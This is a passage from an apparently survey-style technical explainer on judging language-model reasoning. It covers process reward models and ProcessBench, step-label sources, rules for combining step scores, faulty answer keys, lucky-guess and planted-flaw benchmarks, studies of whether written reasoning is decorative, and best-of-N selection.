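The annotators also found errors in some solutions with the right final answer. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These rates are for models from 2024 and earlier, which are weak by current standards. They matter for Monte Carlo labels because the same kind of model generates the rollouts. If half of the successful rollouts on the hardest problems contain an error, a success is poor evidence that the steps before it were sound.

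### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels using ProcessBench and best-of-8. For best-of-8, a small Qwen model wrote eight responses to each problem in seven sets of mathematics and science questions, and each PRM chose one response per problem. The best-of-8 score is the share of chosen responses with the right final answer. All the PRMs in the table started from the same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

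| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Lightman and colleagues' data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Prompted judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, older Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best at judging steps, with less than a third as much data as the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels. But it was the worst of the first three graders at choosing responses, and the order of the three on best-of-8 is exactly the reverse of their order on ProcessBench.

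The reversal is small, since the three best-of-8 scores lie within one percentage point of each other. All three are below the 66.2% achieved by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the eight. The grader trained on the Math-Shepherd data, an earlier collection also made by the Monte Carlo method, came last on both tests, so Monte Carlo labels do not reliably produce good selectors. Only the judge's labels and the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels provide a controlled comparison, because they cover the same 860,000 responses. The human labels cover different solutions, written by an OpenAI model.

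The averages also hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels had the best F1 of all, 74.0, against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, its F1 was 19.4, against 50.7 for the human-trained PRM. It passed only 41% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the human-trained PRM passed 87%. This would be expected if many valid steps on hard problems had been labeled "incorrect" after eight failed rollouts. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data erred in the opposite direction, passing 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and locating 4% of the errors.

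Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by what best-of-8 measures, which is only the final answer. A PRM that rejects Response B because of its algebra loses a point if it then picks a response with a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses the error gains one. To test this, they took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a flawed step. On this subset, too, the three PRMs came out in the opposite order to their best-of-8 scores. The human-trained PRM located the error in an average of 38% of cases. None of the PRMs from other teams reached 30%. (These averages count the four sets equally, although the GSM8K part of this subset has only seven solutions.)

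The developers' remedy is consensus filtering. They label each response twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with the prompted judge, and keep it only if both methods put the first error in the same place. Response B would be removed, because the rollouts score step 2 as correct and a competent judge would not. A sound response to a very hard problem would also be removed if all eight rollouts from one of its steps failed. About 40% of the 860,000 responses remained. A PRM trained on these was about as good on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000, and much better than one trained on the Monte Carlo labels. All three were nearly equal on best-of-8.

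Training on hard or soft labels made little difference before filtering, but after filtering, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that soft labels give many completely correct steps a score below 1, which makes it harder for the model to separate right from wrong. They add that a share computed from eight rollouts is a crude estimate.

The final PRMs the team released, trained on filtered data from a larger collection, scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion) on ProcessBench. They also beat majority voting on best-of-8, with 67.6% and 69.3%. A grader can therefore improve on both tests, and the reversal in the table is better understood as a warning about using best-of-8 alone. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) offers another replacement for plain Monte Carlo labels. It favours steps that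 move the model towards the reference answer, and reports higher F1 than Monte Carlo labels on all four parts of ProcessBench.

### ProcessBench scores in 2026

The table takes most of its figures from a comparison in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) and adds R-PRM's own result.

| Grader | How it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
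| o1-mini | prompted | 87.9 |
| Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model | trained to write an analysis first | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted | 79.3 |
| Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM | trained to output a score | 78.3 |
| She and colleagues' R-PRM | trained to write an analysis first | 70.4 |
| Qwen PRM with human labels only | trained to output a score | 56.5 |

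Surprisingly, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scores higher than two much newer models. Its score comes from the original ProcessBench paper. Neither GPT-5.4-Instruct nor Claude-4.7-Opus is the strongest model its developer now offers, so the table is not a good guide to what the best models can do. It does show that a small trained grader can beat large general models at this task. Fan and colleagues' model scored only 60.3 before training on 3,200 responses with only outcome labels.

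Graders that write an analysis before giving a verdict tend to do well. R-PRM learned from the same human labels as the PRM in the last row and scored almost 14 points more. (She et al. report a gain of 11.9 because their table gives the older PRM an average of 58.5, but its four scores average 56.5.) Some of that gain may come from the larger model that wrote the example analyses. The two rates combined in the F1 score are also worth checking, because they can move in opposite directions. In R-PRM's last stage of training, the share of errors it located on Omni-MATH rose from 40% to 56%, while the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 76% to 66%.

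Most graders are still worse at locating an error than at recognising a sound solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports this for a prompted judge, whose accuracy on flawed solutions fell further as the problems got harder. The paper's PRM, trained without step labels, beat the judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

Small differences between papers don't mean much. Zhang and colleagues list the PRM EurusPRM-Stage2 at 31.3, and Fan and colleagues list it at 46.6, possibly because they turned its scores into verdicts differently. The benchmark is also dated. Its solutions average between five and nine steps, so a good result on them is weak evidence of how well a PRM judges responses that run to thousands of words and repeatedly correct themselves.

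ProcessBench lets a grader read the whole solution before judging its early steps, and *GPRM* (2026), from November, makes use of this. Its grader checks whether each step is correct in itself, whether it still serves the question and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The grader also receives its earlier verdicts as input for the next one. A step's score therefore depends on what follows the step as well as on the prefix. The paper acknowledges that anyone who wants to choose between candidates for the next step must first extend each candidate into a complete response.

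### From step scores to a response score

To rank complete responses, a developer has to reduce each list of step scores to one number. Suppose Response F has four steps, scored 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, and Response G has ten steps, each scored 0.93.

| Rule | Response F | Response G | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.487 | 0.484 | F |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.93 | G |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.93 | G |
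| Last score | 0.95 | 0.93 | F |

The product and the minimum rank these responses in opposite orders. The minimum ranks F lower because F has one doubtful step, while the product ranks G lower because it compounds the small doubts about G's ten steps.

If the scores are probabilities of correctness, multiplying them is the natural way to combine them. The chance that every step is right equals the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on (the chain rule of probability). This holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each score assumes that the earlier steps are right. Lightman and colleagues' labels fit that requirement well because they end at the first error, so every labeled step follows only correct steps.

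Lightman and colleagues note that the product of the step scores is slightly biased against long responses. Part of this bias is justified, because if each of ten steps really has a 7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 52%. The bias is unfair when a grader never gives a step full marks and scores even a copied equation at 0.93. Splitting one step into two then lowers the response's score although the mathematics is unchanged. Using the minimum step score avoids this problem, but it gives a response with one doubtful step the same score as a response with five equally doubtful steps.

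Multiplying the scores makes no sense if they are values. Suppose a policy works through a hard problem and the values after its five steps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The final answer is right, but the product is only 0.03 because the early scores reflect how hard the problem looked at that point. The minimum, 0.2, is low for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score, which takes the whole response into account. For a learned grader, this score estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Adding up the advantages ranks responses to the same question in the same order as the last score, since the sum is Vₙ − V₀ and V₀ is the same for all of them.

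The last score also suits some graders of correctness. Uesato and colleagues' labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. Suppose a grader that predicts these labels gives step 1 a 0.6 chance of being correct and treats the next three steps as certainly correct. It should then score all four steps 0.6, and the last score is the chance that the whole response is sound. The product of the scores, 0.13, is too low because it counts the uncertainty about step 1 four times.

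In experiments, the choice of rule matters less than this reasoning suggests. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM choose among 1,860 responses per problem, and it picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as bad, the minimum did slightly better, with 77.8% against 77.4% for the product. Zhang and colleagues write that the last score is significantly better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels and worse for the others, but their detailed results are more mixed. For a Qwen PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the last score gave 65.4% and the product 64.3% when the responses came from a small model. With responses from a larger model, the last score gave 69.3% and the product 69.5%. Another PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, did better with the product on both models' responses.

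Under the product or the minimum, the lowest step score has the most influence on a response's rank, so its position in the response matters. Zhang and colleagues found that four PRMs from other teams gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released. They conclude that the other teams' PRMs, which developers had tuned for best-of-N, had shifted from judging the reasoning to judging the answer.

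But the tuning may not explain every case. When a response goes wrong, its value falls to 0 at the final step if it hasn't already, as in Response C. A grader that estimates value should therefore give many wrong responses their lowest score at the end. At least one of the four, Math-Shepherd's own PRM, was trained on Monte Carlo labels, so it may have been scoring steps as it was trained to.

The mean penalizes a single wrong step the least. If nineteen of twenty steps score 1 and one fatal error scores 0, the mean is 0.95 and the product is 0. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of the mean with prompted judges, choosing the response with the highest share of correct steps. One judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 65.3% on best-of-8 this way and 67.6% when it compared whole responses in pairs. Fan and colleagues first discard every response whose final answer their grader predicts is wrong,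 then rank the rest by their mean step score.

None of the four rules was designed for a response that corrects itself. In Response E, the model writes B's wrong line, notices the wrong sign and finishes correctly. If step 2 gets a low score for correctness, the product and the minimum stay low whatever follows. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, replace the single step score with two probabilities. The "break" probability αₜ is the chance that step t introduces an error into reasoning that was valid until then. The "repair" probability βₜ is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t, then

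pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ, with p₀ = 1.

For Response E, suppose that α is 0.9 at step 2 and 0.02 elsewhere, and that β is 0.9 at step 3, where the model corrects the sign, and 0.05 elsewhere. Then p is 0.98 after step 1, 0.10 after step 2, 0.91 after step 3 and 0.89 at the end. The response passes if judged by its last score, but fails if judged by the minimum (0.10) or the product (0.08). If the model cannot repair errors, β is always 0 and the formula reduces to multiplying the terms (1 − αₜ), which is the product rule. Multiplying correctness scores therefore assumes that the model never fixes its own mistakes. That was a reasonable simplification for the models of 2023, but it is a poor one for reasoning models that routinely revise their work.

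## When the final answer and the reasoning disagree

A valid step cannot lead from true statements to a false one. If a response uses the facts in the question correctly and every step is right, including the last, its final answer must be right too. A wrong final answer therefore always has at least one wrong step behind it. With a correct answer key, one of the four combinations of verdicts is impossible:

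| | Every step is right | At least one step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | Response A | Response B (a false positive) |
| Final answer wrong | impossible | Responses C and D |

Response C, which derives 5x = 6x − 14 and then writes x = 4, has sound reasoning and a wrong answer only if the grader doesn't count the last step as reasoning. The same is true of a response that answers the wrong question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals. The error is in the last step, which presents that sum as the one the question asked for.

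A wrong final answer proves that a response contains an error, though it doesn't show where the error is. A right final answer makes sound reasoning more likely but doesn't prove it. When a grader requires sound reasoning as well as a right answer, a model's accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

### When the answer key is wrong

Graders sometimes find responses that seem right in every step but fail the final-answer check. Either the grader has missed an error or the check is faulty, because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the checker rejects a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form.

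*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts who had contributed these problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every case where an expert fixed such an error, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

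Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they had physicists review six physics benchmarks. For four of these, the reviewers examined all 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed the model in only 12 cases. In 95 cases the model's answer was right and the grader had failed to recognise it, and in the other 143 the question or the reference answer was defective. (The paper's overall total of 308 errors adds two benchmarks on which the experts reviewed questions regardless of what the model had answered.)

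One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal. Another question asked for the energy of a quantum system without specifying which of two common definitions of spin to use. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a solver could reason correctly and still be marked wrong for using a different definition from the answer key.

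Errors in the answer key make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 questions out of 100. If a model solves 98 questions, including those 4, the check rejects 6 of its answers, 4 of which are right. If a weaker model solves only 50, the check rejects about 52 answers, and only about 2 of those are right.

However, an audit that begins with one model's failures can only raise that model's score. It will miss questions where the model's wrong answer matches the answer key. Ansari and colleagues' corrected scores also come from fewer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116.

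Step-level evaluation can help find wrong reference answers. If a careful grader can find no wrong step in a rejected response, someone should check the reference answer. This only works if the grader reads the steps independently of the reference answer, because a grader who assumes it is right will keep looking until some step seems wrong.

### How often graders catch lucky guesses

A student who mistakenly uses the circumference formula, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2 still gets the right answer, 4π. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a false positive, which it calls a lucky guess. A range of models answered 2,500 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and human annotators classified 16.98% of all the responses as lucky guesses. The ProcessBench rates are shares of only the responses with right answers, so the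 two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

The PRIME benchmark has 2,530 responses to university-level questions. Wang and colleagues took questions from textbooks and examinations and kept only those for which at least one of three strong models reached the textbook's answer. This removed many questions with faulty answer keys, but also any question that was too hard for all three models. Several models then wrote responses, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each response eight times. The researchers discarded every response that received the same verdict all eight times, which left the ones that are hard to judge. Eighteen experts recorded whether the final answer in each remaining response was right, and whether the reasoning was also sound and led to that answer.

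The graders under test received the question, the response and the reference answer. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the experts' labels.

| Grader | Final answer | Answer and reasoning together | Lucky guesses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% | not reported |

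The four graders score within about five points of one another on the final answer, but the best and worst are 15 points apart on the answer and reasoning together. CompassVerifier-32B's developers designed it to compare final answers with a reference. It does this well but accepts almost every lucky guess. A grader that compared answers perfectly and ignored the reasoning would score 0% in the last column. A developer who chooses a grader by its accuracy on final answers therefore learns very little about whether it can detect faulty reasoning.

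The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample, because the benchmark consists of responses that this model judged inconsistently. None of the four models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the table is better evidence of how the two tasks differ than of how well the best current models perform.

### Planted flaws with the right answer kept

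Natural lucky guesses differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a grader accepted one. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took sound solutions to school and competition problems and introduced errors into the reasoning without changing the answer. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) dataset contains 1,001 solutions with four kinds of flaw. The examples in the last column are invented versions for the fraction problem.

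| Flaw | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | deleted a fact from the question but left the solution as it was | the question never mentions the denominator, but step 1 still uses 3x − 7 |
| Shuffled steps | put the steps in random order | x = 14 comes first and 5x = 6x − 14 after it |
| Missing step | removed an essential step | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so x = 14 |
| Circular reasoning | had a model write a solution that merely asserts its answer | "The numerator is necessarily 14, since no other value is consistent with its being 14." |

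One control set contained the 861 original sound solutions, and the other contained 861 solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Nine models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded all of these on a scale from 0 to 3. A verdict counted as correct if the grader gave full marks to a sound solution or anything less to a flawed one. The models also solved the original problems. Sun and colleagues then gave 195 American adults the same tasks and grading instructions.

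| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Passing a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Rejecting a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did better than the people on every task except the last, where most of them did worse. On that task, o1 scored lowest, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. Newer models generally did better, but even the best one gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. The models wrote more reasoning when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. People, by contrast, took less time to grade than to solve.

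The table's comparison of models with people is only rough, because people graded only school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, which were harder for them to grade. People also rejected some sound solutions, so some of their correct rejections may have come from grading harshly in general. They rejected 74.5% of flawed solutions and 16.9% of sound ones, a gap of 57.6 points. The gap is at least 73.9 points for Claude Fable 5, the best model, and between 42.1 and 51.6 points for GPT-5. By this measure, Claude Fable 5 graded better than the people in the study, and GPT-5 graded worse.

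Graders might also have recognised the style of the solutions with wrong answers, because a model wrote them. Sun and colleagues had that model rewrite 240 of these solutions to match the style of the sound ones. The five models they retested still rejected between 89% and 99.6% of the rewritten solutions.

### Why graders follow the answer

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to answer confirmation bias. On this account, a model solves the problem itself and, when its answer matches the one in the solution it is evaluating, judges the steps too leniently.

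As one line of evidence, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify each grader's written reasoning by how it approached the task and how it treated the flaw. Many graders solved the problem from scratch before comparing answers. They often missed the flaw altogether, or noticed something odd and explained it away. The explaining away largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The solution never uses the 15 miles but still arrives at the right answer, 25. DeepSeek R1 noticed the gap but excused it, reasoning that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

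This evidence is limited because Haiku's classifications agreed with the researchers' own only about three times in four, and for closed models it had only summaries of the reasoning. A grader's written reasoning also may not have produced its verdict. Sun and colleagues therefore also looked inside four open models.

They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained each probe on sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-OSS-20B, the best probe told new examples of these apart with about 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had passed. The model's activations for these solutions looked more like those for sound ones. The resemblance grew as the model wrote out its evaluation, from about even odds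 at the start to over 80% just before the verdict.

The researchers conclude that a right answer can override the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning, because the two always matched in its training examples. It would then fail on exactly the solutions that the model misjudged, and its output would move toward the verdict as the model came closer to giving it. A second probe, trained on all three groups, also did little better than chance on the misjudged solutions. This is stronger evidence that the models did not represent the flaw, at least not in a form that such a simple classifier can detect.

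In the last experiment, the researchers took solutions that the model had wrongly passed and raised each final answer by one, leaving the reasoning steps unchanged. They recorded the model's activations at the altered answer and inserted them while the model graded the original solution, a technique called patching. This flipped between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the number in the text instead had a broadly similar effect.

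Patching shows that the final answer helps cause the verdict, but not that the right answer made the model overlook a flaw it would otherwise have penalised. Changing the answer to the fraction problem from x = 14 to x = 15 adds a serious error to the response. An unbiased grader who considers a skipped line of algebra harmless would therefore pass the version ending in 14 and reject the one ending in 15.

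Process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score individual steps, also have this problem. Sun and colleagues tested PRMs on the same solutions and counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It rejected 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. It was also fairly strict overall, accepting only 79.3% of the sound solutions.

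A missing step is hard for a PRM to penalise because there is no line to give a low score to. The PRM has to penalise the next line instead, which is usually true and would be fine if the missing step were there. Sun and colleagues suggest that PRMs give too little weight to earlier steps, and therefore accept a line that is plausible in itself but doesn't follow from them.

They also suspect that the Monte Carlo labels used to train many PRMs contribute to the problem. A strong model can easily fill a gap or put shuffled steps back in order, so its rollouts succeed and the flawed reasoning gets the label "correct". The researchers offer both explanations as conjectures and did not train any PRMs to test them.

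### Is a missing step an error?

Whether VAIR's graders made mistakes depends on what counts as a flaw, which the two benchmarks define differently. Sun and colleagues' instructions for VAIR call logical leaps significant errors and include a worked example in which a solution with its steps in the wrong order gets 1 out of 3. Under Wang and colleagues' instructions for PRIME, reasoning counts as correct unless it contains an actual error or inconsistency. They list missing steps as imperfections, alongside unsimplified fractions, and treat a response with no reasoning as correct by default. A grader who passes "x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so x = 14" has therefore made a mistake by VAIR's standard but not by PRIME's.

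PRIME's standard is reasonable for a reader who can do the algebra. Every written solution omits something, and one that included every operation would be tedious to read. But a pupil who is learning to solve equations may need the omitted line. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, VAIR's missing steps are mostly failures of coherence rather than validity. The 195 people in the study were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so perhaps many of them did not consider the omission a fault.

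A shuffled solution is a similar case. Its statements may all be true, and together they may contain everything needed to establish the answer. GPT-5.4 gave one such solution full marks and wrote that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. That opinion is defensible as mathematics, but it doesn't follow the instructions, which included an example of this fault. The grading scale also allowed a milder penalty, 2 points for a solution with minor errors, but most of the models seldom used it and typically gave flawed solutions either full marks or no more than 1 point.

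Some of the circular solutions are debatable too. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The planted solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and other invented laws, but it also states that 20 plus twice 20 is 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and called the invented principles unnecessary. Sun and colleagues count this as a rationalisation, and Astra did credit the student with an equation that the student never wrote. But checking that a proposed number satisfies the conditions is a valid way to confirm it, so the solution does contain some sound reasoning.

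The clearest case is a problem with a missing premise. If a fact needed to solve the problem has been removed from the question, a solution that uses that fact has invented it, and the right response is to say that the problem cannot be solved. Accepting the invented fact is a grading error by any standard.

VAIR's headline figures therefore combine undetected errors with disagreements about how complete a solution has to be. They also leave out false lines of algebra like the one in Response B, because none of the four methods deliberately plants a miscalculation. ProcessBench and PRIME are better sources for that kind of flaw. Separate results for each type of flaw are more useful than a single score, because a tutoring company and a developer of research software could weight them differently. *PRMBench* (Song et al., 2025) tests PRMs separately on faults such as redundant steps, circular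 logic and missing prerequisites.

### The objection that the steps are decorative

All of this assumes that the written steps are worth judging. Critics object that the steps may be plausible even though the model reached its answer in some other way, a possibility Xiao and Zhu warned of.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether models' answers depend on the individual sentences of their reasoning. They had 16 models reason step by step, removed one sentence at a time, and gave each model the question and the remaining sentences. A sentence counted as necessary if removing it changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93.4% of 486 medical examination questions correctly, but only 1.7% of its sentences were necessary, and Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative.

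Basu and Chakraborty's results vary widely between models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of sentences were necessary on five of the six tasks, but 24% were necessary on medical questions. For two versions of DeepSeek R1, over 90% were necessary on school mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But they acknowledge that xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok 4, which they classify by its behaviour, so their explanation is partly circular.

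The deletion test also has a more basic problem, because the answer can stay the same even if the model used the deleted step the first time. In the paper's opening example, the model writes eleven steps about a patient with kidney injury after a heart procedure, and the last step names the diagnosis and gives the answer, B. If we delete the third step, a model that simply copies the conclusion from the eleventh will still answer B. A model can also reconstruct what is missing. If we delete step 2 of Response A, anyone who knows algebra can still get from step 1 to x = 14.

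Reasoning may also contain more than one route to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a response contains k independent routes, each sufficient by itself, at most 1/k of the steps can be necessary. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, only 0.1% of its sentences were necessary, so they infer that the model would need at least 1,000 routes to a yes-or-no answer, which is absurd.

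If the necessary share is at most 1/k, then a share of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000 as inferred. Two routes are enough to explain the result. If either route is sufficient to reach the answer, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer stays the same and no step counts as necessary.

Basu and Chakraborty's own data show how misleading a low figure can be. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its reasoning, yet only 1.4% of its sentences were necessary. The reasoning as a whole accounted for nearly all of the correct answers, even though almost any single sentence could be deleted. The deletion test measures whether a sentence is irreplaceable, which is a much stricter standard than being helpful.

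*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a less strict measure. It tests a step's effect once with the surrounding reasoning intact and once with that reasoning disturbed. A step counts if the answer depends on it, or if it can lead the model to the answer when the other steps are damaged. Basu and Chakraborty treat the second property as a sign that the reasoning is decorative, because they consider a response faithful only if no single sentence is enough to produce the answer. The two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same step.

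Deleting steps gives similar results in mathematics. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), more than 90% of individual steps in four models' solutions to competition problems can be deleted without changing the answer, at every level of difficulty. The paper interprets this as redundancy, which would mean that models write more than they need to, not that their reasoning is a pretence.

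Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, avoid several of these problems with an experiment on five open models. For each model, they kept only mathematics problems that it solved with written reasoning but could rarely solve without it. They removed every step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it, and cut everything after the point where the model had enough to answer. Then they deleted further steps one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the model still got the right answer in at least four out of five attempts and the shortened text was still something it could plausibly write.

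The remaining steps formed a core from which no more could be deleted. With the best method of choosing deletions, the core averaged between 18% and 31% of the steps, depending on the model and the set of problems. So most steps could be deleted, but a substantial minority were jointly necessary. Deleting steps in random order left a core of similar size, 22% to 33%. If different orders can leave different steps, a core is only one of the sets of steps that would suffice.

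Nikankin and colleagues chose problems that the models could not answer directly, so the reasoning was likely to matter. In the medical studies, it may not have been needed. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) covers 14 models and four medical benchmarks. Asking the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate than asking for the answer alone, and corrupting their written reasoning left accuracy unchanged. This is better evidence that the reasoning is decorative than finding that the answer survives the deletion of a single sentence. Redundancy between sentences could explain that finding, but it cannot explain why reasoning gives no advantage over answering directly.

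In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three closed models on 100 medical questions. They blanked out, one at a time, the elements of each question that the model had cited in its reasoning. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer. The paper also reports that the changes improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the rate of improvement among the 8 to 14 questions each model originally got wrong with the rate of harm among the 86 to 92 it got right. Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

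The objection is therefore strongest where a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, as with many multiple-choice questions in medicine, and weakest on problems that the model can only solve in writing. Even where the objection holds, step-level evaluation is still useful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning produced the answer, as a separate quality from correctness and completeness. An argument can be sound however its author reached the conclusion, so a doctor can still use the written argument to check whether a diagnosis follows from the patient's symptoms.

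However, a step-level grader measures faithfulness poorly, because a step can be correct yet make no difference to the answer, and a reader may not be able to tell this from its wording. Nikankin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reasoning and asked it which steps could be removed, and it was right at most 60% of the time. Probes that read the activations of the model that wrote the reasoning were right at least 80% of the time. The labels also came from that model's internals, which may have favoured the probes, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a control.

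Sound reasoning about one patient is weak evidence of how a model will treat the next if that reasoning did not produce the diagnosis. A more direct test is to change a clinically important detail and see whether the response reflects the change. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, the models failed this test 72.9% of the time on average, meaning that their reasoning did not reflect the new evidence and their answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the destructive edits behind this figure. So most of the unchanged answers were acceptable, but the reasoning given for them still described the patient as they were before the edit.

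## Using each level to choose or steer answers at inference

A model can write many responses to one question, but the user usually wants one answer. Choosing it by vote requires only each response's final answer. Every other method needs a grader, and only some graders can be used before the responses are finished.

### Choosing among finished responses

Suppose a model writes six responses to the fraction problem, whose correct answer is 14, and a grader scores each complete response between 0 and 1. The six answers and their scores are invented.

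| Response | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −14 | 0.9 |

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks 4, which has three votes out of six. It needs no grader, but the answers have to be short enough to compare. It fails whenever the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

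Best-of-N picks response 6, which has the highest score, and returns −14. The method works for any kind of answer, including an essay. However, a single overrated response can lead to a wrong choice, and the chance of getting an overrated response rises with the number of responses.

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the responses that share an answer. The totals are 1.5 for 14, 1.0 for 4 and 0.9 for −14, so it picks 14. The method needs a grader and comparable answers. It does best here only because the numbers were chosen to make the three methods pick different answers, when in practice they often pick the same one.

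A PRM can score responses for best-of-N or weighted voting. The developer also needs a way to divide each response into steps and a rule for combining the step scores, such as taking their product or minimum. The combined score is then used in the same way as a response-level score.

All these methods require complete responses, which can take a long time to generate. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* that, even with a small model, one of Nvidia's most advanced processors needs several hours to write 512 responses to a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The accuracy of best-of-N also typically stops improving beyond several hundred responses, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

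### Dropping weak responses early

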